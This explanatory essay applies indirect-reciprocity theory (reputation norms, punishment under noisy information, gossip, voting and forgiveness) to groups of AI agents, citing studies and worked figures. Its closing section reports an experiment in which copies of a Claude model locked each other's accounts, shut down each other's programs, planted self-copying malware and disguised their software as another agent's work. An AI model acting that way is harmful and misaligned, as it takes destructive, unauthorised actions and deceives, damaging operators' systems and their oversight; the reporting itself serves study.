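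The platform therefore has to look at the recipient's rating as well as the donor's act. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes four principles behind the eight best-known norms that sustain cooperation. A norm combines an assessment rule with instructions on how to treat good and bad recipients. Under these norms, good agents help each other and keep their good ratings. An agent that refuses a good recipient gets a bad rating. A good agent can refuse a bad recipient without losing its good rating. An agent with a bad rating can recover by helping a good recipient.

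These principles leave open how to rate an agent that helps a bad recipient. The agent gets a good rating under the norm called Simple Standing and a bad one under Stern Judging. Under a third norm, Staying, nothing a donor does to a bad recipient changes the donor's rating. In numerical tests of all eight norms with various errors, Staying was stable over the widest range of error rates. A bad rating lasts longer under Staying, so agents have more to lose. A platform using it also would not have to judge whether a refusal was justified. That may matter if the judge is a language model, since the models that Wei and colleagues tested disapproved of nearly every refusal when given only the basic facts.

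### What a stable norm must satisfy

Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a norm is evolutionarily stable exactly when the act it prescribes is the donor's best choice in every situation, meaning every combination of the donor's and the recipient's ratings. Where the norm prescribes help, this requires

(chance of a good rating after helping − chance after refusing) × V > c

where V is how much more a good rating is worth than a bad one in the long run. Where the norm prescribes refusal, the left side must be smaller than c. Under the rule that condemned every refusal, the left side was b even when the recipient was a cheat, so refusing could never be the best choice.

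V equals b for norms like Simple Standing and Stern Judging, which ignore the donor's previous rating. On average, an agent has one turn as recipient before its next turn as donor replaces its rating. On that turn, it receives b if its rating is good and nothing if it is bad.

Errors make helping less worthwhile by narrowing the difference between the two chances. If the platform records the wrong rating with probability m, a helper gets a good rating with probability 1 − m and a refuser with probability m, a difference of 1 − 2m. Suppose also that a share e of refusals pass for help, and that a share f of attempts to help fail and look like refusals. Both norms are then stable only if

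b/c > 1/[(1 − 2m)(1 − e)(1 − f)]

With all three error rates at 10%, b must be more than 1.54 times c. Without errors, any b above c is enough.

Universal refusal also passes the test under any assessment rule. If nobody helps anybody, an agent gains nothing by earning a good rating. A good assessment rule therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that a population will reach it.

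A norm can also require donors to punish bad recipients. This raises V to b + s, because an agent with a bad rating now loses s as well as missing out on b. But punishing lowers a donor's payoff by k and refusing doesn't, so donors would rather just refuse. The platform therefore has to give a bad rating to a donor that merely refuses a bad recipient. Agents need to know which kind of norm the platform uses, because the first kind treats the same refusal as justified.

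### Five kinds of faulty information

*Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares five ways information can fail. In each, q is the share of cases in which no failure occurs.

In the first case, the platform doesn't see what a donor did and leaves its old rating in place. This makes cooperation no harder to sustain. Each act is only q times as likely to affect the donor's rating, but each rating lasts 1/q times as long, and the two effects cancel. The result assumes that agents are long-lived. If the platform sees 1% of acts, a rating lasts an average of 100 turns as donor, and an agent that will shut down before then has little reason to repair a bad one. For short-lived agents, ratings would work better if they were attached to the operator instead of the agent.

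The other four faults all raise the required benefit. The recipient's rating may be unavailable, so that everyone sees "unknown". The platform may assign a rating at random. A donor may try to help and fail, which the platform records as a refusal. Or a defection may be mistaken for help. In each case, refusing to help bad agents sustains cooperation only if b/c exceeds 1/q.

Suppose that b is 2, c is 1, q is 0.4, and punishing lowers the donor's payoff by k = 0.5 and the recipient's by s = 2. With refusal alone, cooperation fails under all four faults because b/c is 2 and would need to be above 2.5. Punishment makes cooperation stable again. For three of the faults, q(b + s) must exceed both c and k, and it is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. For failed help, qb + s must exceed both, and it is 2.8.

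Stable cooperation isn't necessarily worth having, however. When agents treat "unknown" recipients as good, everyone helps everyone, nobody gets a bad rating and nobody pays for punishment. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, an agent's average payoff is

b − c = 2 − 1 = 1

When the platform assigns ratings at random in the other 60% of cases, half of those ratings are bad. At any time, 30% of agents therefore have a bad rating, although all of them follow the norm. Every meeting with one of them costs the pair k + s instead of producing b − c, so the average payoff is

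(1 + q)/2 × (b − c) − (1 − q)/2 × (k + s) = 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.05

If all the agents always defected, each would get 0, so in this case they would be better off without any cooperation.

| What goes wrong | b/c needed if agents only refuse | Does punishment help? | Average payoff in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act goes unseen and the old rating stays | Above 1 | Not needed | 1 (without punishment) |
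| The recipient's rating is "unknown" | Above 1/q | Yes | 1 |
| A defection passes for help | Above 1/q | Yes | 1 |
| The platform assigns a rating at random | Above 1/q | No | −0.05 |
| An attempt to help fails | Above 1/q | No | −0.69 |

The "unknown" and random cases can start from the same evidence, where the platform can identify the correct rating 40% of the time and has no information about it otherwise. The difference between 1 and −0.05 comes entirely from what the platform records when it has no information.

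In this model, refusing to help unknown agents would be worse than treating them as good. Refusal would limit help to 40% of meetings, and it wouldn't deter defection, because an agent is equally likely to be unknown whether it helped or not.

Kim and Murase conclude that punishment works when faulty information doesn't reduce cooperation, because agents then seldom have to punish. They compare this to the principle that people are innocent until proven guilty. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a single enforcer can similarly gain by failing to detect attacks that it would otherwise blame on the wrong agent.

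The earlier paper *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) combines random ratings with overlooked defections. With the payoffs above, if the platform sees every defection but assigns 55% of ratings at random, the average payoff with punishment is 0.04. If it assigns only 10% at random but overlooks half of all defections, the average payoff is 0.83, even though agents have the same incentive to help good recipients in both cases (0.45 × 1 = 0.9 × 0.5). Murase therefore recommends rating agents as good when their behavior is uncertain and making up for the missed defections with severe punishment.

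That advice works only if agents fear a severe penalty they will probably escape. In a public goods experiment with people, Sousa (2010) found that sanctions failed to promote cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. A platform that relies on rare, severe penalties should first check that its agents respond to them.

### The narrow margin for punishment

An older case against punishing on randomly wrong ratings comes from Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*. They searched every combination of 64 assessment rules and nine ways of treating good and bad recipients for those that sustain cooperation, then identified which stable outcome gave the population the highest average payoff.

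With the payoffs used above, refusing bad agents is best when q is above 1/2, and universal defection is best when q is below 3/7. Punishment is best only between these values, when the platform gets about 71% to 75% of ratings right. Harsher punishment doesn't widen this range. If the recipient loses 2.5 instead of 2, the range disappears, because the extra harm to wrongly rated agents cancels the gain from cooperation.

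Even within the range, punishment achieves little. The average payoff with punishment rises from 0 at the bottom of the range to 0.125 at the top. Just above the range, where refusal alone is enough, the average payoff without punishment is 0.75. A platform in this position would gain far more from slightly better records than from letting its agents punish.

Sasaki and Uchida (2026), in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, present a case more favourable to punishment. Their agents punish bad recipients but also pay help forward: after receiving help, they help their next partner whatever its rating. These agents can coexist with a minority that always defects, and punishment can raise the average payoff if punishers lose little compared with the harm they inflict and help is valuable enough. However, the platform in this model never assigns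 a wrong rating, so the result gives no reason to punish on a record full of random errors.

### What people do with unreliable evidence

Agents could avoid these losses by not punishing when the evidence is poor, but people given that choice tend to punish anyway. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) had 192 people in Bonn play a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player had 20 units per round, and each unit a player contributed paid 0.4 to every member of the group. Players then saw a figure for each other member's contribution. Depending on the group, these figures were correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time and otherwise random. In most groups, a player could then pay 1 unit to deduct 3 from another member.

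| Figures that were correct | Punishment allowed | Opportunities in which players punished | Average contribution | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 12.8% | 16.8 | 56% |
| 90% | Yes | 17.5% | 16.4 | 46% |
| 50% | Yes | 25.2% | 11.3 | 10% |
| 50% | No | – | 8.8 | 44% |

Players punished twice as often with 50% accuracy as with perfect information, though a little more mildly each time. The researchers had expected them to punish less as the evidence got worse. At 50% accuracy, the option to punish eliminated most of what the groups could have gained from the game.

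Players who were wrongly punished after contributing at least the average also contributed less in the next round, by about half a unit for each punishment point. The drop was about as large when the evidence was unreliable, even though the punishment could then have been an honest mistake. Grechenig and colleagues recommend a high standard of proof, or no sanctions at all where good information is unavailable.

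Each player in that experiment saw separate figures, so two players could have different evidence about a third. Ambrus and Greiner (2012) tested a record that everyone shared in *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*. Their 339 participants, students at the University of New South Wales, played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, each player contributed either all or none of 20 tokens. In half of the conditions, the record showed 10% of contributions as no contribution, but never the reverse. The conditions also differed in how much harm a player could do by spending one token on punishment.

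| Harm per token spent on punishment | Average earnings, accurate record | Average earnings, faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment allowed | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| 3 tokens | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| 6 tokens, with no upper limit | 25.45 | 23.48 |

When the record was accurate, groups with harsher punishment earned more. When it was faulty, ordinary punishment raised contributions from 4.04 to 9.60 tokens but lowered earnings. That loss was statistically significant in a regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Severe punishment raised contributions to 16.04 tokens, but its costs roughly cancelled the benefit. Earnings changed little in the second half of the game, so Ambrus and Greiner doubt that more rounds would have made ordinary punishment profitable.

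Both experiments fit the theory's warning about wrongly condemning cooperators. They don't test its more hopeful predictions, because neither offered an "unknown" rating or used a record whose only errors were overlooked defections. In Bonn, a wrong figure could hide a free rider or make a contributor look like one. Players also couldn't follow one another from round to round, so the experiments tested punishment rather than reputation. The evidence that punishment works well with "unknown" ratings is therefore theoretical, and Sousa's result is a reason for caution about overlooked defections.

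In Ambrus and Greiner (2019), *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, groups that voted on punishment cooperated more and earned more than groups whose members punished on their own, even with imperfect information. This seems to be mainly because the voting groups punished fewer cooperators. A platform could similarly require several agents to agree before any of them punishes.

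People do take some account of doubt. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, found that how often third parties punished in a laboratory game depended on the quality of the evidence but not on the size of the sanction. By contrast, a single enforcer following Baliga and colleagues' standard would want more certainty before imposing a sanction that does more damage when mistaken. Potential offenders also responded strongly to the expected chance of punishment but not to the size of the sanction. This is another reason to doubt that severity can make up for missed offences, though severe punishment did increase contributions in the experiment with the shared record.

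### Recording "unknown" instead of guessing

A platform should record "unknown" when it doesn't know which agent is guilty. In the five-agent example, the detector can name A when A is only 24% likely to be guilty. If the platform rates A as bad on that finding, other agents will usually punish an innocent agent. If it picks one of the five suspects at random, it will be wrong even more often.

The platform should record "unknown" only when it can't tell which rating an agent deserves, for example because the evidence conflicts or because it can't match the agent to its past record. If the platform failed to observe an act, it can leave the previous rating in place, which does no harm in Kim and Murase's model as long as agents stay around. If an agent tried to help but a network failure stopped it, the platform should avoid recording a refusal.

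Agents also have to treat the entry correctly. In the norms that Kim and Murase find stable, refusing to help an unknown agent counts as defection and earns a bad rating. Punishing an unknown agent must also earn a bad rating if it costs less than helping, since donors would otherwise punish unknown agents to save money. All the agents also have to see the same entry. If a donor sees "bad" where observers see "unknown", the punishment it justifiably gives will look like an attack, which is one way observers come to disagree about who is guilty.

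If the platform marked agents it was uncertain about as "good" instead of "unknown", the average payoff in the example would be the same. But the "unknown" label records that the platform lacked evidence, so the platform can later look for agents that receive the label suspiciously often.

Agents can gain by staying unknown, so it is important to check how often each one is identified. Kim and Murase assume that every agent has the same chance of being identified and can't change it. Suppose instead that one agent can lower its own chance to r, for example by changing names or working through accounts that many agents share. If it never helps, it receives b = 2 whenever it is unknown and loses s = 2 whenever others identify it as bad, for an average payoff of 2(1 − r) − 2r. An honest agent receives 2 but gives up c = 1 by helping, for a payoff of 1. The two payoffs are equal when r is c/(b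 + s), or 25%. At 10%, the defector gets 1.6, and a defector that is never identified gets 2.

Harsher punishment lowers this threshold but can't deter an agent that is never identified. A platform could instead limit the help that unknown agents receive, for example to a quarter of the usual amount, at a quarter of the usual cost to the donor. A defector that stays unknown would then get 0.5, while an honest agent with the usual 40% chance of being identified would get 0.55. Honest agents would also gain by becoming easier to identify. But if the limit applies to every unknown agent, it lowers honest agents' average payoff from 1 to 0.55. The platform could reduce that loss by applying the limit only to agents that arrive without a history and exempting those whose records the platform lost.

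## Keeping allies together when they disagree about who is guilty

Agents that share one record all see the same rating, even if it is wrong. Without a shared record, allies enforcing a rule have to form their own opinions, and a single mistaken observation can then turn them against each other.

Suppose B, C and D are allies that refuse to help anyone they consider a cheat. E is honest, but B mistakes one of E's acts for cheating, tells D, and stops helping E. C still thinks E is honest, so C sees B's refusal as cheating and stops helping B. D believed B's account, so D thinks B's refusal was fair and C's was cheating. D then stops helping C. The alliance has broken up, even though each agent followed the rule based on what it believed.

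### How fast disagreement spreads

Stern Judging spreads such disagreements especially fast. Under this rule, an agent is good if it helped a good recipient or refused a bad one, and bad otherwise. To see how fast, suppose every ally uses the rule, sees every act and judges it by its own opinion of the recipient. Each ally independently reaches the opposite of the prescribed verdict with probability μ. Everyone starts with a good reputation, and each agent acts once per round towards a randomly chosen recipient.

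Let d be the probability that two observers disagree about a typical recipient. If they agree about the recipient, they also agree about the donor unless exactly one of them errs, which has probability 2μ(1 − μ). If they disagree about the recipient, the rule gives them opposite verdicts on the donor whether it helped or refused, so they agree about the donor only if exactly one of them errs. Their disagreement after the next round is therefore

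d′ = (1 − d) × 2μ(1 − μ) + d × [1 − 2μ(1 − μ)]

With μ = 0.05, this becomes d′ = 0.095 + 0.81d. Disagreement rises from 0 to 0.095, then 0.172, then 0.234. It reaches 0.44 after ten rounds and tends to one half, where knowing one ally's opinion of an agent doesn't help predict another's. With an error rate of 1%, disagreement still tends to one half but takes about 52 rounds to reach 0.44.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, prove a more general result. In their model, only some members of a large population see each act. If observers ever miss an act or misjudge one, the share of good opinions settles at exactly one half. This happens because two observers who use Stern Judging and disagree about an agent will keep disagreeing whatever that agent does next, unless one of them makes another mistake or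 misses an act.

At that point the rule no longer protects anyone from defectors. If b is 3 and c is 1, an agent that follows the rule receives help half the time and gives it half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. An agent that always defects also looks good to half the observers but never gives help, so its average payoff is 1.5.

Simple Standing differs from Stern Judging only in approving of agents that help a bad recipient. Two observers who disagree about a recipient therefore both approve when a donor helps, so their disagreement can spread only when a donor refuses. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) gives a method for calculating how opinions settle when many observers judge the same act. Applying this method with the same 5% error rate gives long-run disagreement of about 11% under Simple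 Standing, barely more than the 9.5% that fresh errors alone cause.

Starting with full agreement makes no lasting difference under either rule. In *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) prove that reputations under five standard norms, including these two, settle at a single stable level.

### Which of the eight norms survive

Stern Judging and Simple Standing are two of the eight norms that sustain cooperation when everyone sees the same ratings. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the eight still work when each agent keeps its own ratings. It found that most fail to evolve and that the rest can't sustain full cooperation.

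*Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, 2021) describes the simulations, in which each norm competed with two simple strategies, always helping and always defecting, in a population of 50. Agents saw 90% of acts and misperceived 5% of those they saw. Help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Agents tended to copy whichever strategy was doing better.

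A later paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023), helps explain the results. It sorts the norms (L1 to L8) by how they judge an agent that helps a bad recipient.

| Norms | Judgement of an agent that helps a bad recipient | Cooperation when misjudgements are rare | Outcome in the 2018 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
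| L1, L3 (Simple Standing), L4, L7 | Good, if the helper was good before | Close to complete | L1 and L7 persist at moderate levels; L3 and L4 lose to defectors |
| L2 (Consistent Standing), L5 | Bad if the helper was good before, good if it was bad | About 80% | The population settles on L2; L5 loses to defectors |
| L6 (Stern Judging), L8 | Bad | Half or less | L6 loses to defectors; L8 survives alongside them without cooperation |

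The first group of norms limits disagreement but is too generous to agents that help everyone. Such agents never refuse anyone, whereas an agent that follows the norm sometimes refuses somebody its allies consider good, and loses standing for it. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find that, when errors are rare, these norms resist both rival strategies only if b/c is between 1 and 2. Above 2, agents that always help can spread, and defectors can easily exploit a population full of them. The simulations used a ratio of 5, well above this range.

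Consistent Standing does better because it sometimes condemns agents that help everyone. Any act of help also restores a bad agent's reputation with every observer. But Schmid shows that, at the error rates above, a variant that condemns justified refusals can invade when help is worth between 1.5 and 5 times its cost. Even under the three norms that persist, cooperation usually stayed below 70%.

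These results favour a lenient rule over Stern Judging for allies without a shared record, although Stern Judging works well when everyone sees the same ratings. An operator that moves agents from a platform with public ratings to one without them may therefore need to change the agents' rule.

### Sharing ratings only within a group

Allies often share information with some agents and not others. Two companies, for example, might each keep a list of bad actors that all their own agents consult, without exchanging the lists. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) models this arrangement. Each group has one observer, whose ratings all its members use, and the observers make mistakes independently. Favouritism appears even though every agent applies the same rule to everyone, whereas in Masuda's model of group reputations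 it required a double standard for insiders and outsiders.

Suppose half of all interactions are within a group and each observer misjudges 1% of acts. Under Stern Judging, agents help 99% of insiders but only 50% of outsiders. Under Simple Standing, they help 99% of insiders and 97% of outsiders. Outsiders get less help because they have bad ratings more often, even though agents don't take a partner's group into account. Their ratings are worse because their own group's observer approved of acts that another group's observer condemned.

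Simple Standing, the lenient rule, again has a drawback. If half of dealings are inside the group, b/c must be below 2 for the rule to resist agents that always help. If 80% are inside the group, b/c must be below 5. Stern Judging instead requires b/c to be above 2 when there are many groups and half of dealings are inside the group.

Each company's agents could end up mostly refusing the other's solely because the companies' honestly kept lists have drifted apart, though this may look like a deliberate boycott. If comparing the lists shows that the companies disagree mainly about agents that refused somebody whose rating was also in dispute, the likely cause is the way the companies share information.

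### Merging opinions by gossip

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) explains why allies need to agree. Suppose A is deciding whether to help B, and C is watching. Whether C later helps A depends on C's opinion of B, which A can't see. If A's opinion of B is independent of C's, A gains nothing by treating good and bad agents differently. It does best either to help everyone or to help no one, depending on how much a good reputation is worth. Murase and Hilbe prove that when opinions are independent, no norm of helping only good agents is evolutionarily stable.

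They measure agreement with two probabilities. One, h, is the chance that an ally thinks well of a random agent. The other, written h_G, is the chance that it does so given that another ally does. If opinions are independent, the two are equal. If everyone agrees, h_G is 1. For Stern Judging, their stability condition reduces to

2h_G − 1 > c/[b(1 − 2μ)]

With b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.05, h_G must be above 0.69.

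Gossip can raise it. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues that Murase and Hilbe analyse, each agent first judges the others from separate observations. One randomly chosen agent then copies another's opinion of a third, and this repeats many times. If τ measures the amount of gossip, then

1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ)

In the example, Stern Judging becomes stable once τ exceeds about 0.22. In a population of 100, this means that each agent replaces its opinion of every other agent about 11 times between rounds of play. Cooperation at that point is only 61%, and raising it to 90% takes about 59 replacements per opinion. AI agents can exchange messages quickly, but the computing costs money and each exchange reveals something about the agents' dealings.

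Copying also makes opinions more alike without making them more accurate. If one of five allies is wrong about an agent and they copy each other at random until they agree, there is a one-in-five chance that all of them end up wrong.

A public judge whose verdicts all the allies adopt would produce full agreement at once, with far fewer messages, but it would concentrate the harm from mistakes on fewer agents. If each of 20 allies separately misjudges 5% of good acts, a well-behaved agent loses the help of about one ally at any time. An agent misjudged by a judge with the same error rate loses the help of all 20. The average loss is the same in both cases, but agents misjudged by the judge can't turn to anyone else, so they need a way to appeal.

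Murase and Hilbe note that making opinions agree may itself take substantial resources. They test their norms only against agents that act differently, not against agents that judge differently. They also point to a similar finding in research on punishment, where any one group member who punishes stands to lose too much if the group disagrees about whether an offence occurred.

### Scores that absorb a single bad act

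Allies can also limit disagreement by reacting less to each observation. Under the norms above, one misjudged act is enough to get a good agent labeled bad. An ally could instead keep a score for each agent that rises after a good act and falls after a bad one, and treat the agent as good as long as its score stays above a threshold. A single misjudged act would then rarely change how the ally treats the agent.

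Schmid finds that adding such scores to the eight norms works very well, even as errors become more common. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* presents the same remedy for populations that would otherwise split, because of private observation, into subgroups that cooperate little or not at all with each other.

Random forgiveness doesn't work as well. Agents in long two-player games often recover from mistakes by occasionally overlooking a defection. Schmid tested similar generosity in how agents act and in how they judge others, and found that the eight norms still couldn't sustain cooperation.

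Agents can exploit tolerance. Suppose allies condemn an agent only if its last two acts both looked bad, and each ally misjudges 5% of acts. Ignoring disagreements about recipients, an ally then has only a 0.25% chance of wrongly condemning an agent that always behaves well, down from 5%. But an agent that defects every second turn looks bad twice in a row less than 5% of the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, it earns an average of about 2.4 per round, compared with about 2 for the agent that always behaves well.

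A longer memory would expose this pattern, because half of the agent's acts would look bad. Allies could therefore tolerate one bad act in a short period but also limit the total over a longer one. The limit over the longer period only works if agents have stable names and lasting records.

### Voting on guilt

Allies can also agree to be bound by a vote. Suppose five allies each judge an accused agent correctly 80% of the time, whether it is guilty or innocent, and their errors are independent. The outcome depends on how many votes a sanction requires.

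| Votes needed | Chance of sanctioning a guilty agent | Chance of sanctioning an innocent one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.74 | 0.007 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |
| Any number, if all five make the same errors | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A majority vote among five allies sanctions fewer innocent agents and misses fewer guilty ones than a single ally's judgement. Requiring all five votes almost eliminates wrongful sanctions but lets two thirds of guilty agents go unpunished. If the five allies are copies that make the same errors, they always vote the same way, so voting is no better than one ally's judgement at any threshold.

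If the allies initially gave the accused a 20% chance of being guilty and their errors were independent, three or more guilty votes out of five would raise that chance to 80%, and a unanimous vote would raise it to 99.6%. If their errors were identical, a unanimous vote would raise it only to 50%. An enforcer that mistook those identical votes for five independent opinions would still put the chance at 99.6%, which would meet almost any standard of proof.

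Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. Anthropic found that copies of its Claude models often make the same choice even when they have many options. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

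If the five allies' errors were identical in half of all cases and independent in the rest, a majority vote would sanction 87% of guilty agents and 13% of innocent ones. An enforcer could test how independent its voters are by giving them old cases with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake. Measuring each voter's accuracy separately wouldn't reveal this.

Discussion before a vote can make the result worse. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts shared by all four favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Allies should therefore put all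 their evidence in one file first, and then vote separately. This doesn't protect them if the evidence in the file is wrong, since they would all be relying on it.

A vote keeps allies together only if they all accept the result as a shared verdict. If one ally refuses to help the condemned agent, even an ally that voted to acquit must treat the refusal as justified. Otherwise, their disagreement about the accused becomes a disagreement about the agents that punished it.

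### How language models gossip and judge

Gossip can greatly increase cooperation among language-model agents. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a donation game in which no two agents met more than once. Only the recipient saw what the donor did. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, and later donors could read all the messages before deciding whether to help.

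When the game had no fixed end, the four reasoning models never helped without gossip, but helped 69% to 100% of the time with it. Among chat models, GPT-4o Mini's helping rate rose from 36% to 99% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 8% to 60%. The reasoning models mostly criticised defections they saw, while the chat models mostly commented neutrally. The agents sometimes praised a defector or criticised a helper by mistake, but cooperation remained high.

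The content of the messages mattered too. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or a 0 without telling the agents which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Even after the researchers explained the code, several models still did worse than with full messages. A full message can include the reason for a refusal, which other agents need to judge whether the refusal was fair.

Every agent in ALIGN read the same messages, so the system was closer to a public record than to opinions that spread from one agent to the next. ALIGN shows that agents can build a useful record without a platform to rate them. It doesn't test allies that gossip in private, or show that agents can repair a split between groups that have heard different things.

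Allies that read the same message may still judge it differently if they run on different models. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of people who helped or refused to help somebody, and asked whether each person deserved a good or a bad reputation. All but one of the models judged that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. Most also approved of helping a bad person, but some condemned refusing to help one while others accepted it. For nearly all the models, judgements also varied with the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, and even more with the situation.

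Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that judged by each model's rule. Llama 3.3 70B, whose judgements came close to Stern Judging, produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same reputations and almost none when opinions were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly judged by the act alone and produced moderate cooperation in both cases. These models are now old, but the theory predicts this reversal in which rule produces more cooperation.

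The researchers also tried to change the models' rules with instructions. Telling a model that its aim was to maximise cooperation made it more likely to approve of all help and condemn all refusals. That is the simplest assessment rule, and it punishes agents for refusing to help known cheats. An operator that wants allies to accept justified refusals should therefore state the rule as well as its purpose.

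Allies that are copies of one model are likely to judge a refusal by the same rule, but they may also make the same mistakes about what happened. Different models are more likely to catch each other's mistakes, but they may disagree about whether the refusal was fair. Allies could avoid much of this trade-off by separating the task of establishing the facts from the task of judging them. Several different models would vote on the facts, such as whether A refused to help B. Ordinary software would then rate A by applying one agreed rule to those facts, using the same existing rating of B for every ally.

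## Keeping a mistaken punishment from escalating

Even a careful enforcer will sometimes punish an innocent agent. That agent may see the punishment as an attack and retaliate, and the punisher may then see the retaliation as a second offence. If other agents join in, the original punishment can end up being a small part of the total harm.

### Two agents that copy each other

The simplest case is a pair of agents that both play tit-for-tat, where each starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. If A misreads one of B's cooperative moves as a defection, A defects in the next round while B still cooperates. In the round after that, B copies A's defection and A copies B's cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until another mistake occurs, which is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation.

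Let x be the probability that an agent cooperates in a given round, and ε the probability that an error reverses a move. An agent cooperates in the next round if its partner cooperated and there is no error, or if its partner defected and there is one:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x)

In the long run x stops changing, so x′ = x. This gives 2εx = ε, or x = 50%, however small ε is. The error rate determines only how quickly cooperation falls. If errors occur 5% of the time, cooperation falls to 67% after ten rounds and 56% after twenty. If they occur 1% of the time, it takes about 100 rounds to fall to 57%.

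Now suppose that each agent forgives a defection with probability g. It intends to cooperate with probability x + g(1 − x), so

x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)[x + g(1 − x)]

and the long-run level of cooperation is

x = [ε + (1 − 2ε)g] / [1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − g)]

With ε = 0.05 and g = 1/3, the cooperation rate is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. Forgiving only one defection in ten would raise cooperation from 50% to 74%.

Generosity also helps people cooperate despite errors. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner helped to offset this reduction.

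### How much forgiveness still deters

An agent that forgave everything would deter nobody. The documentation of egttools, a software library for evolutionary game theory, gives the level of forgiveness for generous tit-for-tat as

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Each agent receives R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, it receives T and the other receives S.

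Each term is an upper limit on g that deters a different kind of cheating. An agent that defects once gains T − R. If its partner retaliates in the next round, which happens with probability 1 − g, the agent loses R − S. A single defection therefore yields no net gain on average if g is at most the first term. An agent that always defects receives T when its partner forgives and P when it doesn't, for an average of gT + (1 − g)P. This is no better than R if g is at most the second term.

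With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so an agent can safely forgive up to one defection in three. In the donation game both terms equal 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b is 3 and c is 1. An error rate of 5% lowers that limit to 63%, because errors weaken the link between what an agent does and how its partner responds. The limit assumes that the two agents will meet again. If there are no errors but only an even chance of another round, it falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

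*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) credits Molander with working out the safe level of generosity in 1985. It also describes a simulation of evolving strategies. At first, agents that nearly always defect seem certain to take over. Near-strict tit-for-tat then spreads as their numbers fall, and much later a version that forgives about a third of defections replaces it. Forgiveness succeeds in the simulation only after stricter agents have reduced the number of defectors.

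Defectors still gain from forgiveness below the limit. In the donation game with 5% errors, two agents that forgive a third of defections earn 1.75 each per round, compared with 1 under strict tit-for-tat. A permanent defector earns about 1.1 against a forgiving agent and only 0.2 against a strict one. Defecting earns less than cooperating in either case, but an agent that defects anyway does much more damage to a forgiving partner.

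### When other agents join in

With more than two agents, a punisher may itself be punished by observers who think the sanction was unfair. A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows how this can spread. Suppose that a share w of sanctions looks unjustified to observers, and that each of those draws k new sanctions. One sanction then leads to an average of wk more, those lead to (wk)² more, and so on. As long as wk is below 1, the total is

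1 + wk + (wk)² + … = 1/(1 − wk)

If k is 3 and 20% of sanctions look unjustified, one sanction leads on average to a total of 2.5, counting the first. If 30% look unjustified, the average total is 10, and from one third upward it has no limit. In a real group the chain would end when it ran out of agents willing or able to punish, but by then it might have involved nearly everyone.

Small reductions in w have a large effect near the threshold. Lowering it from 30% to 20% prevents three quarters of the sanctions. Allies whose opinions have drifted apart could easily be above the threshold. A platform can avoid the problem by letting only itself impose sanctions, which reduces k to zero as long as the agents obey.

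A platform that lets agents punish each other can estimate wk from its records, but only if each punisher records which act it is punishing. In this illustration, wk equals the share of all sanctions that respond to earlier sanctions. If 60% of sanctions are responses, the average chain has 2.5 sanctions.

### Three agents in one codebase

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents started such a conflict on their own. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a Python program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. Each copy had its own machine, and the program ran on a fourth machine that all three could change. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs per model.

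With every model, the agents soon decided that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and planted malware that copied itself. Some disguised their software as another agent's work, so a victim that retaliated could have punished the wrong agent.
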